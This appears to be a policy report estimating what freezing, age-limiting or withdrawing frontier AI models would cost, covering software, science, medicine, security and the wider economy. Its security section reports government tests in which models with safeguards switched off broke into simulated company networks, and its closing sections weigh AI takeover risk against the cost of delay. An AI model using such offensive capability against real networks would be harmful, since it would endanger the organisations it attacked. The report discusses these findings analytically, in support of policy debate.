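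In Anthropic's June data, Opus was the most capable model family and handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and office sessions. This suggests that most people outside programming used weaker models. However, a cheaper model isn't necessarily an old one, and many users may have had no access to Opus or not wanted to pay for it.

Trials are better evidence because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. They take a long time to publish, though, so the model is often out of date when the results appear. Such a trial can show that the old model was useful, but not how much more a new one would add.

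What users would lose also depends on the restriction. If governments stop all new frontier models today but leave the existing ones in use, nobody loses anything on the first day, and after t years the best available models are t years old. If governments instead allow access only to models that are at least a year old, users immediately lose a year of progress but get better models as newer ones turn a year old. The freeze is milder during the first year and harsher afterwards, provided that development continues under the one-year rule.

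In December 2026, the one-year rule would take users back to models such as Claude Opus 4.5. METR gives it a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper end of the uncertainty at 2.3 times the central estimate, or about 11 hours. Today's best public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. By these figures, the rule would cut the time horizon by a factor of about 2.5 to 5.5.

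### Software, mathematics and AI research

Software engineering has some of the clearest evidence of what recent models add. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two.

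Rewriting an existing program suits AI particularly well because engineers can test the new version against the old one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures work closer to ordinary development, where instructions are incomplete. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task writing the problems and the criteria for marking them. A change scores zero if it has a fault that would stop the maintainer from accepting it.

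| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | FrontierCode 1.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Kimi K3 got about four-fifths of Opus 5.5's score on the older test, but about two-fifths on the new one, which requires larger changes and has stricter criteria. Companies would therefore notice the loss of the best models mainly on their harder projects.

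Much everyday work is easier than that. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, the data company Snowflake tested coding agents on 65 changes that its engineers had already made. An agent running Opus 5, a predecessor of Opus 5.5, completed 62 of them at least once in three attempts. A freeze would leave companies with models that can already do most work of this kind. Withdrawal would be much more disruptive, because people would have to maintain large programs that AI wrote and few people have read closely.

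The strongest AI results in mathematics are only weeks old. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). A computer has checked the proof line by line. A restriction could delay the next such proof. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that major mathematical results became possible only with models well beyond GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Mathematicians limited to year-old models would probably still have a useful assistant, but one that couldn't produce most of the recent breakthroughs.

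AI research has come to depend on these models just as quickly. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* covers the company's September report that Claude led 26% of this work, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time. Anthropic uses its own definition of "leads", so the 26% is hard to compare with figures from other companies. Still, the change suggests that the models of late 2025 could not have taken over this work. People who want to slow AI down would count losing this help as a benefit, at least where the help makes models more capable.

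Other scientists use general models more modestly. An Anthropic study of 207,049 Claude research sessions found that data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*). Existing models could keep doing this under a freeze, and older ones could probably do much of it.

### Office work, diagnosis and tutoring

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in customer service. It covered 5,172 support staff at a software company, some of whom received suggested replies from a tool built on GPT-3. Access to the tool raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for new staff. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so a rule limiting companies to year-old models would preserve this gain.

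Newer systems deal with customers directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, the insurer Travelers built an assistant with OpenAI that guides customers through their first report of a claim and answers questions about their policies. An assistant that handles a whole claim needs to be more reliable than one that suggests a sentence to an employee, so these systems may depend more on recent models.

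Office work follows a similar pattern. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those who used the late-2022 version of ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and wrote better texts. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, raised law students' productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested.

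These experiments tested people who used AI for one task at a time, but companies are now giving agents longer jobs. Between February and the summer, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Some of these departments probably started with very few users, but the trend suggests that office work is starting to depend on the same recent abilities as programming.

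Anthropic is an extreme example of heavy use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was processing more contracts and closing more sales per salesperson. But non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A freeze on frontier development might harm such a company less than its heavy use suggests, because better models would not give its staff more time to read.

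Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates general models, with a group of general physicians at medical diagnosis. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

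An earlier version, which Microsoft described in June 2025, reached 80% accuracy on hard cases from the same journal when paired with OpenAI's o3. A freeze or a one-year rule would therefore leave doctors with nearly all of the accuracy measured so far. Real patients may describe their symptoms badly or fail to return for tests, and a newer model would not necessarily solve these problems.

In tutoring, how schools use a model seems to matter more than how new it is. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores there by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils in the country typically gain in a year. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) reports that pupils in 18 Tennessee schools seldom used the AI tutor they were offered, and that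 it made little difference. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. Stopping new models would not affect any of these tutors, but withdrawing existing models would end the successful programme along with the others.

### Activities that run on specialist systems

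Weather forecasters already rely on specialist AI. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to much of Europe, put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System into regular service. The centre reports that the system beats physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, such as the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The centre still runs its physics-based model alongside the AI system, and needs it to work out the current state of the atmosphere from observations.

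General models have not replaced these systems, but they may soon help to build them. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test of coding agents in which one of the 34 tasks is to train a medium-range weather model. Restrictions on general models could therefore slow the development of new weather models without affecting forecasts from existing ones.

**Fraud detection.** In 2025 the payments company Stripe introduced a specialist model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe said the model raised its detection rate for "card-testing" attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers work. A payment system has a fraction of a second to accept or refuse a card, so a small specialist model has a lasting advantage over a large general one. General models are better suited to slower follow-up work,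 such as summarising a case for an investigator.

**Recommendation.** Social networks and video sites use specialist models to choose what to show each person. Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described one with 1.5 trillion parameters in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). In tests on real users, it improved results by 12.4% over the company's earlier approach. Its design is based on language models, but it is trained on people's clicks and viewing instead of text.

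General models have gone furthest in replacing specialist ones in recommendation. In *PLUM* (2025), Ruining He and colleagues at Google explain how they adapted Gemini models to recommend YouTube videos. A freeze would leave such a recommender with an ageing base model, and withdrawal could force YouTube back to its earlier methods. Even a specialist model could run into a compute limit. Zhai and colleagues used up to about as much training compute as GPT-3, and MIRI's draft treaty would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run of that size.

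**Factory inspection.** At its plant in Neckarsulm, Germany, Audi uses AI to check about 1.5 million spot welds on 300 cars in each shift. Workers with ultrasound devices could previously test only a sample. The system therefore checks far more welds, though this doesn't establish that it judges each one more accurately. It analyses data recorded during welding, so a general model's ability to discuss a photograph of the car would add little.

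**Reading medical images.** In Sweden, the MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with either Transpara, which is specialist software, or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using Transpara found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. General models can interpret scans too, but a hospital can't simply replace Transpara with one, because regulators approve medical software for a stated purpose. The scanners and the screening programme would keep working under all three restrictions.

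### Cybersecurity and defence

In security, a model's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's model, whereas in most other activities it depends on what the model can do for its user. If a restriction limits attackers and defenders equally, a bank may be no less safe than before. If only the bank complies, it becomes easier to rob and also loses the productivity gains from the model.

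Defenders could fall behind attackers quickly. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models can handle has been doubling every 4.7 months. If attackers' models kept improving at that rate while defenders used the same models for a year, the attackers' models could handle tasks about six times as long (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9).

Recent tests suggest that attackers already benefit from frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In July 2026, government testers had models attack another simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models, with their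 safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven.

AI also helps defenders find and fix software flaws. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them. Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before attackers could use it. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos later found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, which suggests that restricting defenders to year-old models would leave many flaws undiscovered.

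Finding software flaws no longer seems to be the main difficulty. OpenAI says the bottleneck is deciding which reports are genuine, testing the fixes and installing them. If attackers also complied with a freeze, it could therefore help defenders by giving them time to work through the backlog with today's models.

Criminals are unlikely to obey a restriction, and they can use open-weight models, which stay available regardless of the law. Under a freeze, defenders would start with better closed models, but their advantage would shrink as open-weight developers caught up. Withdrawal would be the worst case, because law-abiding companies would lose their best tools while criminals kept the models they had downloaded. Governments could reduce this problem by exempting approved defenders, as the Commerce Department did for some users of Mythos 5 in June.

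The case for an exemption is weaker for organisations that neglect basic precautions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks observed so far used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. A hospital with ten-year-old computers probably needs new computers more than a frontier model, which it may also lack the staff to use.

Defence is relative in the same way, but the main opponents are states that could agree to the same limit. Some of the largest reported gains in military work came before general models were in wide use. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps selected targets using Maven, which combines image recognition with other data. With it, about 20 people could do work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A ban on new general models would leave such a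 system in service.

Armed forces also increasingly want general models, for example to analyse intelligence and write software. If both sides gave up better models, neither would fall behind the other, whereas a mutual limit on office software would still make both countries less productive. A government that doubted its rival's compliance would ask for a military exemption. This would be a large loophole, because a model good enough to write military software could also help to develop its own successor.

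### The three restrictions compared

In the table, E marks a point that a measurement or past event directly supports, and I marks an inference. "Withdrawal" means companies switch off the general models they control. Copies of open-weight models would remain.

| Activity | No new frontier models | Only models at least a year old | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Current gains stay; harder projects wait (I) | Routine work continues; large rewrites slow down (I) | Work stopped mid-task when Anthropic switched off two models in June (E); longer-term maintenance suffers (I) |
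| Mathematics | Existing proofs stand; new ones come more slowly (I) | Few breakthroughs on famous problems (I) | Mathematicians lose the assistant too (I) |
| AI research | Current speed-up stays (I) | Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research at the start of 2026 (E) | Pace returns to roughly what people can manage alone (I) |
| Customer service | Little change at first (I) | A GPT-3 tool already raised output by 15% (E) | Companies need more staff (I) |
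| Legal and office work | Little change at first; agents stop improving (I) | Models from 2022 and 2024 already saved time (E) | Drafting and searching take longer (I) |
| Medical diagnosis | Current accuracy stays (I) | A system using o3 reached 80% on hard cases (E) | Doctors lose a second opinion (I) |
| Tutoring | Little change (I) | Little change (I) | Good and bad programmes both end (I) |
| Weather, fraud detection, factory inspection, medical imaging | Specialist systems keep running (I) | The same (I) | The same, though upgrades may take longer without coding agents (I) |
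| Recommendation | Adapted general models age (I) | YouTube's researchers used models from 2024 (E) | Some sites return to older methods (I) |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders' lead over open-weight users shrinks (I) | Defenders fall behind anyone who ignores the rule (I) | Attackers keep Kimi K3, which can break into a simulated network (E); defenders lose more (I) |
| Defence | Little relative loss if rivals comply (I) | Serious loss if rivals don't (I) | Specialist targeting systems remain; analysts lose help (I) |

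The middle column has the most evidence because researchers have tested old models for longer. For the first column, nobody can measure what models that don't exist yet would have added, and forecasts are a poor substitute. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that predictions made on January 14 for software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative about a month later.

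### Countries and companies that rely on foreign models

Most countries have no frontier developer, so another government can restrict their access without asking them. When the Fable order took effect in June, businesses and government users in allied countries usually had no right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

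Almost none of these countries can build their own frontier model, because the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they negotiate guarantees of access, share facilities with their neighbours and run open-weight models on their own computers. Open-weight models protect these countries better against losing today's abilities than against falling behind, because China could stop its companies from releasing the next model.

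A government can afford to run such a model, but the cost is not trivial. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. That would fill the memory of 18 H100s, which cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. A country would need many such clusters to serve its whole civil service.

An open-weight model would probably cover most of what users now get from a closed one for drafting, customer service and tutoring, since much older models were already useful. Kimi K3's results suggest that it would cover much less of the hardest programming and security work. Kimi K3 achieved two-fifths of the top score on FrontierCode 2.0 and succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro should narrow the gap.

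American companies depend on foreign models too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its SWE-2 model by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. If the United States forced its own developers to stop building frontier models, Cognition could keep SWE-2 and build its next model from a newer Chinese release.

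If a one-year rule covered only American companies, many of their customers would probably switch to Chinese models. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so customers limited to year-old American models could get something better by downloading a Chinese one.

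## What would a restriction cost the economy?

A halt to new frontier models might cost about 1% of GDP over a decade, or it might leave the economy at a fraction of the size it could have reached by 2045. The loss depends mainly on what those models could have done. A fall in investment and share prices would come sooner and is easier to estimate.

### Three kinds of cost

The economy would lose whatever future models would have added. If governments also withdrew existing models, companies would lose tools they already use. Investors who paid for data centres in the hope of better models would lose money, which could reduce spending elsewhere.

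Most of the proposals described so far, including MIRI's draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's pacing rules, would give up future gains and upset investors but leave today's models in service. The Sanders–Casar bill might also remove some models already on sale. The Fable order removed two models on sale but did not stop work on the next ones.

### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

The largest estimate of lost gains comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI can do any human job unaided and make copies of itself. Output in Agent World is

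Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωM)]^0.65

where K is capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of people each agent can replace. In Tool World M is zero, so population limits growth. In Agent World companies can add workers by buying chips, and some of the agents do research, which raises A.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with random values for the unknowns. For example, an agent could do the work of one to ten people, and the number of agents that a given amount of compute could support varied by a factor of 1,000. The number of agents per unit of compute influenced the results more than any other unknown, and there is no direct evidence for it.

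Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy.

The figure of 3.6 depends on a few simulations that grew explosively, outcomes that Sytsma calls potentially implausible. A typical run ends with an economy about 1.7 times as large as its Tool World counterpart, which is what the median growth gap produces over twenty years. Growing at the average rate of 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make the economy only 2.1 times as large. The average ratio is higher because explosive runs raise it far more than they raise the average growth rate. Suppose nine runs out of ten have a gap of 2.6 points and the tenth has a gap of 15. The average gap is 3.8 points, but the tenth economy ends up more than 15 times as large as its counterpart,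 which pulls the average ratio up to 3.0.

Most of the extra growth comes from handing research over to AI. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those in which agents made up over 90% were growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. In this model, a compromise that kept people in charge of most research would give up nearly all of the extra growth. Many supporters of restriction want such a compromise because their greatest fear is AI that does its own research.

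The gap between the two worlds probably overstates the cost of a freeze. A freeze would leave today's coding agents in service, and they already work for hours without help, which Tool World does not allow. Sytsma also assumes that alignment succeeds, displaced workers move smoothly into other work, and nothing goes badly wrong, so he treats the result as an upper bound on the benefits.

Sytsma then estimates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost output. This is a single total for the whole period to 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few explosive runs. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

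### Why other forecasts are smaller

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu starts from the finding that AI could affect nearly 20% of US tasks, and estimates that companies could profitably use it for about a quarter of those, or 5% of all tasks, within ten years. He estimates that productivity would rise by 0.7% over the decade, which implies a saving of about 14% on each affected task, and that GDP would rise by about 1.1%.

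Other economists do the same multiplication with bigger numbers. One forecast in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that they earn 60% of all wages, which gives a gain of 18% over ten years. In *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025), economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give an estimate in between. They expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth.

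*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios but gives no probabilities for them.

| Forecast | What AI can do | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks, profitably | GDP 1.1% higher after ten years |
| OECD economists | What the current generation can do | Productivity about 3 to 7% higher after ten years |
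| Anthropic Institute, modest change | A little cognitive work | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial change | More cognitive work | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme change | Almost half of today's cognitive work | GDP 32% higher in 2030 |
| RAND, median simulation | Any human job | GDP about 70% higher in 2045 than with tools alone |

Apart from the dates, the main difference is how easily AI can replace people. Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as complements, so the work AI can't do limits total output. In a simple version of their model where labour is the only input, if AI did a tenth of all tasks at no cost, output would rise by at most 23% (1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.23), because people would still have to do everything else. RAND's agents can take over any job, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

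The models also differ in how they treat research. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical experiments hold research back. They think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

This disagreement affects both the estimated cost of a freeze and the case for caution. If Acemoglu is right, a freeze would cost little, but the models it prevented would probably not be very dangerous. If AI could do any job and most research, a freeze would cost far more, but the case for caution would also be stronger.

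### What existing models could still add

A freeze would preserve much of the gain in the smaller forecasts, which are largely about existing AI. The OECD estimate is explicitly for the current generation of AI. *AI Economics* (2026) describes an Anthropic estimate, based on how people use Claude, of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 7 to 20% over ten years. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even the OECD's range is several times Acemoglu's.

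Most of these gains have yet to arrive, since only about a quarter of American businesses were using AI in October. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes how a new general-purpose technology usually gets better and cheaper before companies invest in it and adopt it, and national productivity rises only later. The models of 2026 could therefore keep raising productivity for years after a freeze. If governments withdrew those models, the economy would lose these gains too.

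Some evidence suggests that AI adoption is slowing. AI spending by customers of Ramp, a spending-management company, has been flat since July, according to *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), an *Economist* article in Hindustan Times. If companies are holding back because today's models are too unreliable, a freeze would cost more than the forecasts for existing AI suggest. If the obstacle is price, cheaper ways of running the same models could remove it.

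### The shock to investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other big data-centre builders will spend around $800 billion in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). American growth depends less on this spending than the amount suggests, because GDP subtracts imports and about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computer equipment, much of it made in Asia. Estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 range from 92% to "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). The low estimates subtract imports.

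Federal Reserve economists calculate that AI investment, after subtracting imports, added 0.14 percentage points to US growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 points, out of total growth of 2.1%, in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026)). Because some of this investment is spent on imports, a halt to construction would hurt chip exporters such as South Korea as well as the United States.

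The consultancy Capital Economics told CBS News that a 10% fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off American growth. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 share index would take about 1% off GDP, because richer households would spend less. The telecoms bust offers a more severe case for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that American telecoms companies cut their investment by 60%, from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002. If AI spending fell as much, the same ratio of spending to growth implies a loss of 0.6% of GDP, or about 1.6% when combined with the 20% fall in shares. That would be a sharp slowdown, but not necessarily a recession.

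A restriction need not cause so large a fall. Companies would still need data centres to run existing models for customers, and the AI Futures Project's simplest pause would leave all the compute available for this. But investors have paid for growth that they expect better models to bring. AI chips also lose value quickly, unlike the fibre-optic cables of the telecoms boom, many of which were still useful long after the companies that laid them had failed.

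Share prices have already fallen without a restriction. On November 5, after the Democrats' midterm victory, the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day as investors worried about limits on construction. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 (The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). On November 25 the index briefly fell to 20% below its October record, and chip shares had fallen more than 43% from their June peak (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*).

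These falls show that investors react to the prospect of regulation, but they don't show how strongly, because higher interest rates, new tariffs and doubts about debt hit the same shares at the same time. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG thinks that interest rates are the real problem, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). If the boom ends for these other reasons, a later restriction will destroy less investment.

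### Who would lose first, and who might gain

A restriction would probably hurt "neoclouds" first. These are small companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. The ten listed neoclouds owe $100 billion, three times their combined annual revenue, and only two make a profit. By November 25 investors wanted a yield of almost 18% to hold CoreWeave's bonds, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

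By October 2026, the AI industry and its suppliers had borrowed nearly $850 billion that year, and their total debts exceed $3 trillion. The fund manager Pimco bought $18 billion of a $27 billion bond for one Meta data centre, and investors such as pension funds and insurers then bought parts of it. Nvidia has guaranteed as much as $300 billion of its customers' debt, so a restriction could reduce its sales and also leave it repaying debts that its customers can't.

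Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* adds that pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most private credit, which is lending by funds instead of banks. Banks also lend to these private credit funds. Loans to different data centres can also depend on the same few tenants. In a simulation by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, roughly 30% of private losses came from missed payments that spread between connected companies (Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*). If the losses forced these lenders to cut lending elsewhere, the damage could exceed the 1.6% estimated above.

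Companies that sell existing models might do well at first, because they could keep charging for those models without paying to train new ones. That advantage would shrink as open-weight models caught up.

Other industries would face less competition for workers, chips and electricity. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom. It also reports that builders in parts of the country can't find workers. In west London, where data centres take up much of the local grid capacity, some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

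A restriction that prevented Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would protect office and professional workers, such as accountants, but deny other workers, such as electricians, a large pay rise. In that scenario, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would be without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Pay in all other jobs is 34% higher.

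Workers as a group would lose almost nothing from a restriction. In this scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% but labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore about 1% lower than without AI (1.32 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99), while the income of capital owners is about 80% higher. By this measure, the economic cost of a restriction would fall mostly on investors, unless governments had planned to tax the gains and share them out.

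### Comparing a delay with a reduction in risk

RAND's figures allow a rough comparison between a one-year delay and a lower risk of catastrophe. Sytsma estimates that having self-replicating agents a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with future output discounted at 8% a year. Let c be this cost, 0.6 years of GDP. Let V be the value of everything the economy would produce up to 2045. Sytsma treats a 10% increase in Tool World's output as worth 1.2 years of GDP, so V is about 12. Assume that a catastrophe would destroy all of it. If p is the risk that remains after the delay, the delay is worthwhile when

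reduction in risk × V > (1 − p) × c

The factor (1 − p) is there because a delay costs nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay would have to take off the risk.

| Risk without a delay | Delay costs 40% of GDP | Delay costs 60% | Delay costs 380% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 3.9 | Not worthwhile |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.7 | Not worthwhile |
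| 5% | 3.3 | 5.0 | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The 40% column corrects for the year of ordinary growth that Sytsma's formula also counts. The formula would give about 20% for an economy growing at 2% without any AI. The 380% column uses the top of RAND's range (the 95th percentile). It makes delay look worse than it is, because a catastrophe would also destroy much more output if the economy were booming. Even if the investment shock cost 1.6% of GDP for three years, it would raise the 5-point threshold by only 0.4 points.

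*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a range of 25% to 75% for the risk of catastrophe. The low end is a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100, and the high end comes from the AI Futures Project. At either level, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about four percentage points. On these assumptions, the delay would not be worthwhile for someone who puts the whole risk below 3%, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

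It is much less certain that a delay would reduce the risk at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the effect using cumulative hazard, h, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−h). If the risk is 75% (h = 1.39), a month's pause at the start of the transition to very powerful AI would lower h by 0.117, reducing the risk to about 72%. If companies moved their research compute to safety work during that month, the risk would fall to about 68%. But after about month 16 of the transition, pausing raises the risk, because a dangerous model is already running and there is little left for safety research to prevent. The timing of a delay could therefore matter more than its cost, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research would progress.

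### Objections to the comparison

Opponents of delay can object that GDP leaves out the people who would die while waiting for better medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.7 percentage points.

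However, an average hides the conflict between people's interests. A patient with two years to live might reasonably accept a large risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, while a healthy child has much more to lose. The delay would also cause fewer deaths if specialist tools kept improving, or if clinical trials were the main limit on new treatments.

A longer restriction is harder to justify. RAND estimates that giving up autonomous agents until 2045 would cost 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP, so the restriction would have to cut the risk by up to 10 to 23 points to be worthwhile. It is even harder to justify for a country that restricts AI alone.

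Supporters of restriction can reply that the calculation ignores everyone who would live after 2045 and values a human life only by what it adds to output. Sytsma notes that preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount. But an infinite value would justify a delay of any length for even a tiny reduction in risk, so it cannot help a government choose between a six-month pause and a 20-year one.
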